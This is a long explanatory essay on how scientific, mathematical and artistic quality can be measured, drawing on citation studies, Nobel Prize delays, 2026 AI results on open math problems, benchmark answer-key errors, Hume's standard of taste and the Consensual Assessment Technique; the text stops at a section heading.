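Ten years is too short a time to judge some papers. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, did not attract many citations until 2002. Anthony van Raan named such papers "sleeping beauties" in 2004, according to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*. Using somewhat arbitrary thresholds for how long a paper was rarely cited and how few citations it received in that time, he found that about 0.01 per cent of papers qualified.

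Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the thresholds with a continuous measure, the beauty coefficient B. On a graph of a paper's citations per year, they draw a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. If ℓ is the height of the line in a given year and c is the paper's actual number of citations that year, then

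B = sum of (ℓ − c) / max(1, c), over all years up to the peak

A paper whose citations grow steadily to their peak has a B of 0. One with no citations until a peak of 20 in the tenth year has a B of 90. If the same peak comes after 50 years, B is 490.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers that had at least one citation. They found no gap in the values between ordinary papers and sleepers and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional, but this is true only of mild delay. A B of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1 per cent, and a paper can reach that with no citations for ten years and then a peak of eight in one year. Only the top 1,000 papers, about one in 22,000, have a B of at least 318.

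Sleeping papers often wake when researchers in another discipline find a use for them. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80 per cent got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field. The second-highest score belongs to a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide, which woke in 2007, when research on graphene was growing quickly. But people may already be using an idea while the paper on it sleeps. Statisticians were using principal component analysis long before Pearson's paper on it woke in 2002. Harold Hotelling had developed the method independently in the 1930s, and statisticians who used it didn't cite Pearson.

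Most papers without citations never attract attention later. Van Raan's earlier work, summarised in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), found that the chance of waking from a deep sleep drops rapidly as the sleep gets longer. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that a ten-year-old paper with no citations will probably never get any. Early citations are therefore a reasonable guide to the typical paper. To judge whether they are also a reasonable guide to exceptional work, one would need to know what share of the most important papers started slowly, rather than what share of slow starters became important.

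### Prizes

A prize committee can wait until other scientists have tested a discovery. Its decisions separate a few winners from everyone else but don't distinguish among the rest. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) lists some of the people the physics committee passed over in 1925 who never won, including Arnold Sommerfeld and Paul Langevin, both famous for decades. Failing to win is therefore weak evidence against a scientist.

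The chances of winning a Nobel prize also depend on the field. In *Work honored by Nobel prizes clusters heavily in a few scientific fields*, John Ioannidis, Ioana-Alina Cristea and Kevin Boyack sorted the science prizes from 1995 to 2017 into 114 fields. Five fields, led by particle physics and cell biology, accounted for more than half the prizes but only 10 per cent of the papers, CERN Courier reports. These five received about ten times as many prizes per paper as the other fields.

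The wait for a Nobel Prize has grown. The table shows figures from *The Nobel Prize delay* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2014).

| Time from discovery to prize | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years, prizes before 1940 | 61% | 48% | 45% |
| Within 10 years, prizes after 1985 | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| More than 20 years, prizes before 1940 | 11% | 15% | 24% |
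| More than 20 years, prizes after 1985 | 60% | 52% | 49% |

In physics, the average wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has grown by about 1.2 per cent a year, which doubles it every 58 years. Syukuro Manabe shared the 2021 physics prize for climate modelling he did in the 1960s, as Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* notes. The three science prizes in 2025 were for work from 1984, 1989 and 1995, according to The Daily Free Press. One exception is the gene-editing method CRISPR–Cas9, which won its inventors a prize after eight years, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* (2023).

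Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues suspect that important discoveries are becoming rarer, at least in physics, so that committees have to look further back. The astrophysicist Martin Rees told National Geographic (2014) that the trend may instead reflect "a growing backlog of potential winners". Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues reject this explanation mainly because some major recent discoveries, such as graphene, won quickly. But a committee with a backlog might also choose the most spectacular discoveries ahead of older ones.

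A small surplus of deserving discoveries would be enough to create the backlog. Suppose a committee honours one discovery a year and scientists make an average of 1.2 that deserve it. After 50 years, ten discoveries are waiting, and a new one waits ten years for its turn. The growing delay is therefore poor evidence that science is getting worse, though it makes prizes less useful for judging recent work.

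### Space in reference works

Historiometry, the statistical study of eminent people, uses the judgements of historians and editors. In 1903 the psychologist James McKeen Cattell ranked 1,000 people by how much space several biographical dictionaries gave them. Napoleon came first and Shakespeare second. Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* (2003) applied a similar method to the arts and sciences from 800 BC to 1950. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that each new work has about the same chance of success at any point in a career. Sinatra and colleagues later found much the same for physicists.

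Reference works tend to agree about who matters most, but their editors read the same histories and each other's books, so their agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if they had worked independently. The length of an entry also depends on how much there is to tell, and a conqueror's wars take more pages to describe than a mathematician's proofs. Murray's scores can't be used to compare people across fields, because he gave 100 to the leading figure in each one, such as Newton in physics and Beethoven in music.

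Historiometry works only for people who are already eminent. A median professional has no entry in any of these books, so the method can't measure how far the best are above the median. It also requires a long wait. Murray's book, for example, came out 53 years after its 1950 cut-off.

### Comparing past discoveries in pairs

Experts can also compare discoveries directly. In 2018 the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the scientist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to choose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their field. They described the survey in an article in *The Atlantic*, which Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* quotes at length. One question might pair the discovery of the neutron with that of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. In physics, 93 researchers from the world's top departments judged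 1,370 pairs. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how likely a discovery from each decade was to be judged more important than one from another decade.

If about 100 discoveries were compared equally often, each appeared in about 27 pairs, and its share of wins has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A decade's discoveries together appeared in about 300 pairs, which reduces the error to about 3 points. The survey is therefore much better for comparing decades than for ranking individual discoveries.

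Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s highest, and Clancy's *Science is getting harder* describes a broad decline since then. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century were rated higher than those from the first, with no obvious trend within the second half. According to ArtsJournal's summary, *We’re Spending More On Scientific Research But Are We Getting Less*, Collison and Nielsen conclude that science produces its most important breakthroughs at a nearly constant rate despite a vast increase in spending.

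Clancy adds that even a level trend is disappointing, because the numbers of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980. If discoveries were as good on average as before and committees were choosing the best from a larger pool, the winners should have become more impressive.

The main objection is that there has been less time for the importance of recent work to become clear. By 2018, a discovery from 1925 had had 93 years to enter textbooks and lead to other discoveries, while one from 1985 had had 33. A fair comparison would require knowing what physicists thought of the 1925 work in 1958, when it was also 33 years old. Collison and Nielsen leave out the 1990s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize by 2018. But the same problem affects the 1980s. The 2018 survey covered only prizewinners, so it couldn't include the work from 1984 that won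 the physics prize in 2025, and the physicists were judging an incomplete set of that decade's best discoveries.

Even if their verdict is right, the physicists of the 1920s weren't necessarily more capable. Clancy's own explanation is that a discovery of a given size now takes more knowledge and effort. If so, comparing an AI system's discoveries with those of the 1920s would understate the AI's ability, so the comparison should use human work from the same period as the AI's.

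### Rating present work

Suppose that 20 physics discoveries made in 2026 will eventually win a Nobel Prize, and that the waits between discovery and prize follow the pattern of prizes since 1985. Three of the discoveries will have won by 2036 and eight by 2046. If an AI system was responsible for five of the 20, and the early winners were a random sample, there would be a 40 per cent chance that none of its discoveries had won by 2036. In practice the early winners aren't a random sample, since a discovery that others can confirm quickly is likely to win sooner than a theory that needs a new instrument to test it.

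The delay also affects ratings of living people. Recent prizes reward outstanding work done 30 or 40 years ago, so a rating based on them puts the scientists who did that work at the top. The best scientists working now, whom a forecaster wants to compare with AI, may be younger and have no major prize. A person may still be working when recognition comes, but developers replace AI models within months, so a verdict in 2046 on a model from 2026 would come too late for any decision about that model.

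Comparing AI and human papers of the same age removes the advantage of older work. In practice, though, this means relying on citations from the first year or two, and short-term citations are known to predict long-term impact poorly (Wang, Song and Barabási, *Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact*).

### TastyBench

*TastyBench*, an early-stage project to measure the research taste of AI models, accepts this limitation in order to get quick results. Instead of asking experts which proposals are good, as TASTE does, the team tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations fastest. It measured this "citation velocity" by fitting a straight line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months:

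citations after t months = a + bt

The slope b is the velocity. A paper that gains four citations a month has a b of 4.

The team started with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. Each paper had at least 20 citations, and the team kept the 38 about better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, without the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs and recommended which one a researcher should pursue. The team turned these choices into Elo ratings. The taste score was the correlation between those ratings and the papers' actual ranking by velocity.

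Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, all since superseded, did about equally badly. It made no difference whether the prompt asked for a good project or for the paper that had gained citations faster. Summaries of 300 to 400 words, available for 25 of the papers, didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when it could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. The team treats that score as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste and is quite confident that these models fall short of it.

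That conclusion is too strong. The team did not test any people, which both it and a commenter regard as a key weakness, so nobody knows whether a person could score 0.525 from the core ideas alone. Reviewers' scores at NeurIPS in 2014 had almost no correlation with the later citations of accepted papers, so humans might do as badly as the models. The correlation of 0.525 is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.72, because it is based on only 38 papers.

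The TastyBench team calls citation velocity a flawed measure, since it may reflect the authors' prestige or their access to computing power. The sample contains only published papers whose experiments worked, so it can't test whether a model recognises a bad idea. Requiring 20 citations also excludes papers that attracted little attention, and a 15-month window misses any that become widely cited later. In effect, TastyBench tests whether a model can identify which papers gained citations fastest in a group that had all done reasonably well.

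The commenter suggested giving a model a summary of a field as of the model's training cutoff, asking it for about five research topics, and comparing them with what researchers went on to publish. This would make it harder for the model to rely on remembered outcomes. The team replied that this test assumes researchers did the right thing.

### Quality, usefulness or visibility

The best evidence that citations measure quality is that Q identifies Nobel laureates. Q and the prize aren't fully independent, because winning raises a scientist's status and brings more citations. But most winners now wait more than ten years for the prize, so the ten-year citation count for the winning paper is usually complete before the prize can affect it. Q also identified laureates better than the other measures did when Sinatra and colleagues used only papers from early in each career. Citations therefore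 seem to capture something expert committees value, at least when averaged over many papers.

The link is much weaker for single papers. CERN Courier reports that only one of the key papers behind the science Nobels from 1995 to 2017 was the most cited paper of its year. According to Clancy, the most cited paper of all time is "Protein measurement with the Folin phenol reagent". It describes a laboratory method that thousands of researchers needed, but few would call it the greatest discovery in science. A contribution can also be so important that researchers no longer need to cite it. Clancy points out that physicists no longer cite Newton when they discuss gravity.

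The method paper suggests that citations measure usefulness, and some sleeping beauties support this. Ke and colleagues report that Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. Then a well-known paper in network science used his data to test a way of finding communities in networks, and others adopted the data as a standard test case. The study had become useful to a field that barely existed when he wrote it, though its quality hadn't changed.

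How long scientists take to notice a biomedical paper is almost unrelated to how long inventors take. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two beauty coefficients, which measure delayed recognition, for each of 852,919 papers. One was based on citations in other papers and the other on citations in patents, and the correlation between them was only 0.09.

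Citations also depend on visibility. In 1955 Eugene Garfield proposed the index that later became the Web of Science, one of the main citation databases. His paper was rarely cited until around 2000, after he had written further articles on the subject and influential works had cited those. Clancy describes a study by Chu and Evans which found that the more papers are published in a field, the less likely each new one is to join the most cited 0.1 per cent. The new papers may be less important, or authors in a crowded field may keep citing the few works that everyone knows, so that an excellent new paper gets few citations because few people notice it.

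## Solved open problems as a measure

Citations and prizes take years to arrive and depend on other people's attention. Mathematics has a quicker measure, which is whether someone has settled a conjecture. A conjecture is a precise statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved, so whoever settles one has done what everyone who tried before failed to do. In 2026 AI systems settled hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous, so mathematics now provides the clearest evidence of how AI compares with the best people in a research field.

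### A lower bound on achievement

Solving an open problem sets a lower bound on the solver's ability, because the solver might also have managed something much harder. How high the bound is depends on who had already tried and how hard they tried. If 30 experts each made a serious, independent attempt with probability p of success, the chance that all of them would fail is (1 − p)^30, which is below 5 per cent if p is more than about 10 per cent. Thirty failures are therefore good evidence that such an expert had less than a 10 per cent chance of success, and 300 failures would be similarly good evidence that the chance was below 1 per cent.

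Nobody knows how many times people have attempted most problems, because mathematicians rarely publish their failures. When AI systems began solving problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI asked in *FrontierMath* how hard people had tried to solve them and whether they mattered. Past effort is better documented when one person can describe it. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, says GPT 5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

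Even long attention from experts can be a misleading sign of how hard a problem is. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a note from about two years earlier on why people believed three conjectures about how hard certain problems are to compute. One reason in each case was that many people had looked for a fast algorithm without finding one, which he called worth noting but not mathematical evidence. In October 2026, AI systems refuted all three conjectures. People who believed that no faster algorithm existed had little reason to keep looking for one, so decades of attention may have included few serious attempts to refute the conjectures.

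One of the three conjectures concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The best previous algorithms took about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and Anthropic's algorithm takes about n^1.9992. For a million numbers, the change in the exponent alone saves about 1 per cent of the steps. The size of the improvement is a poor measure of the achievement, which was to break a barrier that most experts thought was real.

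A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems the model tried. A mathematician with the same 6 per cent chance who attempted 30 such problems in a career would solve about two. The model's total is much larger partly because it can make thousands of attempts, with each success taking about three hours of computing on average. OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026), so outsiders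 can't use the failures to set an upper bound on its ability.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. The author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems, many of which come from a shared library called Mathlib. If the code passes, the theorem is true. Checking a proof this way requires far less ability than finding it, so the judges don't need to be as good as the solver.

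On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read, but a day later the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced their "full confidence" in it (Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*). Others soon shortened the code to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. The length of a machine's first proof is therefore a poor guide to the theorem's difficulty.

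Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the question people wanted answered. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where volunteers run their AI agents on open problems. The site reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Some were valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, and some results were already known. Many of the problems came from a catalogue of number sequences and had never been famous.

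Mismatches are less likely when the statement is short and uses standard definitions. OpenAI's October release included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part ½. The model proved that none has a real part above ⅞. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error. They report that 42 per cent of the 372 problems have a complete Lean proof, while Hindustan Times reports 127 problems, or 34 per cent. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers and repaired 14. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

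### Questions, theories and explanations

Posing a problem can be a greater achievement than solving it. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove". Once he had the right preliminary definitions, the proof took only a few pages. A measure based on the difficulty of proofs would give him almost no credit for the theorem, because the hard part was finding the definitions.

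Explaining a proof also takes skill and work, which a count of solved problems leaves out. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked since around 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. After OpenAI's model proved it, she spent several weeks doing almost nothing but trying to understand the proof, with help from the conjecture's author, other specialists and GPT-6 Astra, according to her husband Scott Aaronson in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026). Mathematicians have also started a project on Terence Tao's blog to turn the computer code for the Riemann hypothesis into a text that people can follow, according to Леви in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*.

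Many mathematicians value problems mainly for what people discover while trying to solve them. Jordana Cepelewicz, an editor at Quanta Magazine, calls problems "interesting journeys" and says that AI models skip to the end (*Mathspocalypse now*, The Week, 2026). Twenty-eight Fields medallists warned in an open letter that companies using open problems as benchmarks could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls, though he says this isn't a prediction.

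AI solutions can still contribute to theory. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Within about a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, The Decoder reports. It takes longer to judge whether a solution leads to new work than whether it is correct. Leech and colleagues therefore rate OpenAI's results on significance, originality, follow-up work and practical use. They call the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis unprecedented in significance, and four other papers in the release cite it. But they also quote a view that it contains little new, since the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

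### Counting the most-mentioned problems

Individual problems are hard to compare, but a ranked list can show whether the overall pace of solutions has changed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before early December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

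Thirty-two solutions in six months is a rate of 64 a year, 16 times the old record and at least 70 times the average for 1992 to 2025. Flaws in the ranking could hardly explain a change of this size, since both rates come from the same list. The flaws matter more when someone uses a problem's rank as evidence of its difficulty.

Papers often mention a conjecture because they assume it. Many results in computer science depended on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve. Before OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026, a researcher could cite it in many papers without ever trying to prove it. Such mentions show that a conjecture is useful, but they are only indirect evidence that it is difficult.

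A different ranking allows a rough test of whether the problems that seem most important are also the hardest for AI. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) used language models to compare 1,273 problems in pairs, judging their significance, reach across fields, practical effects and fame. OpenAI's October results covered 90 of the top 500. Even if the company had given its model all 500, its success rate would be 18 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the 4,000 problems overall. The top problems were therefore no harder for the model than the rest, and may have been easier. The comparison is imprecise because OpenAI may have tried harder on famous problems and one proof can settle several related entries.

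Fame also affects which problems get solved. dlscience (2026) found 890 conjectures in papers posted over about six weeks, or about 7,400 a year, so a list of 100 leaves out nearly all of them. Companies have a commercial reason to choose famous ones. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI and Anthropic have used mathematics as marketing, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The 32 per cent in djbinder's list is therefore probably higher than the share of ordinary conjectures that AI could have solved with the same effort per problem.

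The number of mentions measures attention, which combines fame with usefulness to other researchers. Attention is related to difficulty because a well-known problem has probably defeated many capable people. The list is therefore good evidence of a sudden change in mathematics, but a problem ranked 20th isn't necessarily harder than one ranked 80th.

The list also suggests that AI does not mainly find counterexamples. Some might expect it to, because a single example can disprove a general claim and a machine may find one by searching through far more cases than a person could. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, according to djbinder. Leech and colleagues count 78 among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 per cent. A counterexample can also be a major result, as the one for the unit distance conjecture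 was.

### Dividing the credit

The 32 solutions include some by AI systems and some by people with heavy AI assistance. When people and AI solve a problem together, the lower bound applies to the combination.

Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks with an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude, and together they proved it, 167 years after it was posed. Port writes in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that Alpöge proposed the initial strategy and Claude later supplied several surprising and crucial steps. Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit than himself, Singal writes. But the proof doesn't show that Claude would have succeeded with only the statement of the problem, or that a less able mathematician could have guided it to a proof. Anthropic could test both by running the same model without guidance and with several different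 mathematicians, though only on problems whose solutions it had not seen.

The Clay Institute has to decide whether Alpöge can receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says that discussions continue and that the rules predate the AI era, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. Port notes that the rules allow several solvers to share a prize but don't mention AI.

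The first result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, involved less human guidance but has caused a bigger dispute. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians coordinated the process but didn't contribute to the mathematics, according to Port. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. They ran for a combined 880,000 hours, about as many as a person working full-time would work in 440 years. The proof therefore sets a lower bound on what a very large team of agents can do, but a single agent working for a few hours might have found nothing.

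OpenAI says that it started on the prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge, believes that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model, as Live Science reported in September. If Buckmaster is right, the model may have had an important hint, and the proof is weaker evidence of what it can do alone. Even if OpenAI is right, it had learned from news of a rival's success that a solution was within reach and worth the expense.

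On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of blow-up, which needs no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the related Euler equations. Terence Tao's post on these results describes heavy use of AI, so these results are also joint achievements of humans and AI.

OpenAI's October release is better evidence of what an AI can do alone. thezvi reports that most of the results came from a single prompt, which told the model to solve the problem fully even if it was "open". The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis was an exception. OpenAI has published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders have to rely on the company's description for the others. The humans' main role was choosing the problems, most of which they could find in the mathematical literature.

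### When the answer key is weaker than the candidate

Lean can't check the answers to most research questions in science, so someone has to work out the correct answer first, and they can make mistakes. Experts in theoretical physics supplied the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which relate to current research and have unpublished answers. Many of the experts adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers by changing some of its parameters. One problem moves a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day, and *TheoPhysEval* estimates that other experts would have needed several days without AI.

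The agents had to give answers that were hard to guess, usually numbers, and each attempted the whole set once with web search and once without.

| Model | Correct out of 50, with web search | Correct out of 50, without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 per problem. Its score is too close to the maximum to show how much better it could do. With only 50 problems, its three-problem lead over Opus could be due to chance. Web search made little difference to most agents, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the research literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at well-defined calculations, even in specialised topics.

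At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the team consulted the experts who had set those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected them, all of Astra's answers to those problems were right. The one remaining failure was a problem that no model solved. It asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and it depended partly on a play on words in the question.

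Errors in an answer key matter more as candidates improve. Suppose that 3 of the 50 reference answers are wrong, that candidates make their mistakes independently of the key, and that a candidate's wrong answer never matches a wrong answer in the key. A candidate who gets 30 per cent of the problems wrong will disagree with the key on about 34 per cent of them, and will be right in about one in eight of those disagreements. A candidate who gets only 2 per cent wrong will disagree with the key on about 8 per cent, and will be right in about three quarters of those disagreements.

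Examiners who test a very strong system should therefore recheck the answer key wherever the system disagrees with it. Rechecking works in physics because an expert can repeat a calculation and find a mistake. It would work much less well for TASTE, because no calculation can show that a researcher's preference was wrong.

Correct calculations are also only part of physics. AI had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026, and Chandra and colleagues say this is because well-defined calculations come late in research. Physicists first have to construct a theory, ask the right questions about it and turn those questions into calculations. When a problem proves too hard, good researchers find an easier one that is just as interesting. In the team's experience, current agents do this badly, and when asked for new problems they focus on details that people find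 dull. The team did not measure these weaknesses and acknowledges that other researchers may have had different experiences.

### Judging people after AI proofs

A solved problem can no longer serve as a measure, and a new one has no record of failed attempts by experts. After the 3SUM result, Gasarch suggested a new conjecture, that no algorithm can do better than about n^1.5 steps, and joked that it would last until AI reached n^1.499999. If AI tries a new conjecture before people do, the conjecture may never acquire such a record, and solving it will then show little about how the AI compares with humans. The Week reports that some researchers have also stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers so that bots can't collect them.

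Universities used to treat a difficult theorem as evidence of its author's ability, but they can no longer be sure that the author found the proof. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that departments still have to decide on admissions, hiring, tenure and promotion. He discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider any work from before July 2026 but at most three works from then on, and test how well the candidate understands them. The videos that the theory conference STOC now requires serve a similar purpose.

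A limit of three papers removes the reward for producing many with AI, and questioning can expose candidates who don't understand their own results. But someone can learn to explain a proof they couldn't have found, so questioning tests a different skill from the one that theorems used to demonstrate. Another common suggestion is to count only good papers. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic (2026) thinks most authors could identify their own good papers, but finds it hard to say what makes one good and doubts that the number of ordinary papers has entirely stopped mattering.

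Schaffner and Torgler (2026), in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, would give credit for choosing questions, recognising failure and making decisions that others can audit. This comes closer to measuring research taste, but it depends on expert assessment, which is subject to the same disagreement as peer review. A committee also can't credit conjectures that a candidate has kept private.

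The hiring proposal's cut-off date also puts newer mathematicians at a disadvantage. Candidates with a long record can still present any number of theorems from before July 2026, when a proof was better evidence of its author's own ability, but students who began their doctorates that autumn will have few or none.

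## Judging artistic quality

Nobody can prove that *Moby-Dick* is a better book than *Typee* the way a mathematician proves a theorem. Anyone comparing novels, paintings or performances has to rely on people's opinions, or on outcomes that depend on those opinions, such as prizes, prices and lasting fame. Philosophers have long asked whether a judgment about a work of art can be correct at all.

### Hume's standard of taste

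In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume points out that nobody treats all tastes as equal, though he accepts that beauty depends on the feelings of those who perceive it. He is responding to the view that feelings can't be wrong because, unlike beliefs, they don't refer to anything outside themselves. On this view, if a thousand people feel differently about a poem, all of them are right. But someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as ridiculous as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. People accept that tastes are equal only when the works seem nearly equal, as they usually do when people compare the best living novelists.

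Hume's standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", critics with good sense and delicate perception who have practised, compared many works and freed themselves of prejudice. He illustrates delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until they empty the barrel and find an old key on a leather thong. The men's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the barrel, but convincing anyone would have been much harder. Literary critics never have such physical proof, so the best they can do, according to Hume, is to show an opponent that a principle the opponent already accepts applies to the work in dispute.

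Philosophers have often objected that Hume's standard, the verdict of good critics, is circular, because we seem to recognise good critics by their liking for good works. Hume replies that whether a critic has good sense, experience and an open mind is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. His second test is lasting admiration. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, and he still pleased readers in Paris and London in Hume's day, long after the fashions and jealousies of Homer's own time had disappeared.

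Even Hume's true judges disagree about some works. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks there is no standard for deciding which preference is right. If so, writers can be only partially ranked, with Milton above Ogilby but no correct order between Ovid and Horace. There may then be no single best living novelist, and the question of whether an AI system writes as well as the best living novelist may have no definite answer.

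### The Consensual Assessment Technique

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a way to measure creativity that resembles Hume's joint verdict. Her definition, which Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, quote, is that a product is creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". The Consensual Assessment Technique usually works like this:

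1. Researchers give everyone the same task, such as making a collage or writing a short poem.
2. They recruit judges who know the field, often five to ten of them.
3. Each judge works alone, sees the works in a different random order and rates their creativity on a scale such as 1 to 5. The judges receive no definition of creativity and don't have to explain their ratings. They rate the works only in relation to one another.
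4. If the task is new, the judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researchers can check that "creativity" isn't another name for one of these.
5. The researchers calculate how reliable the judges' average is and use it if the reliability is at least about 0.70.

The fourth step gave reassuring results for collages. *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* (Baer and McKool, 2014) reports that creativity ratings correlated at 0.81 with ratings for novel use of materials, but at only 0.13 with technical quality and −0.26 with neatness.

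The reported reliabilities in 21 of Amabile's studies range from 0.72 to 0.93. These figures are for the average rating of a whole panel, often of about ten judges, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.34 for a single journal reviewer. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), ten published poets rated 205 three-line poems about science fiction, each written by a student in ten minutes. The poets' average rating had a reliability of 0.83. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single poet's ratings had a reliability of about 0.33, almost the same as a single journal reviewer's.

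Kaufman and colleagues also had 106 students rate the poems. The average of ten students' ratings would have had a reliability of only 0.58, but the average of all 106 had a reliability of 0.94. Even so, the students' average correlated only 0.22 with the poets' average. Random error can't explain the low correlation, because correcting for the unreliability of both averages raises it only to about 0.24. The students as a group had consistent taste, but it was only weakly related to the poets' taste.

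Experts' and non-experts' judgments differ less in some fields than in others. Cseh and Jeffries cite studies in which novices came closer to experts on short stories than on poems, and students' ratings of films correlated very highly with critics' ratings. When three groups judged children's collages, art teachers had a reliability of 0.88 and psychologists 0.73. Researchers therefore can't assume whether lay judges are adequate until they have compared them with experts on the same kind of work.

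### Why scores don't carry over

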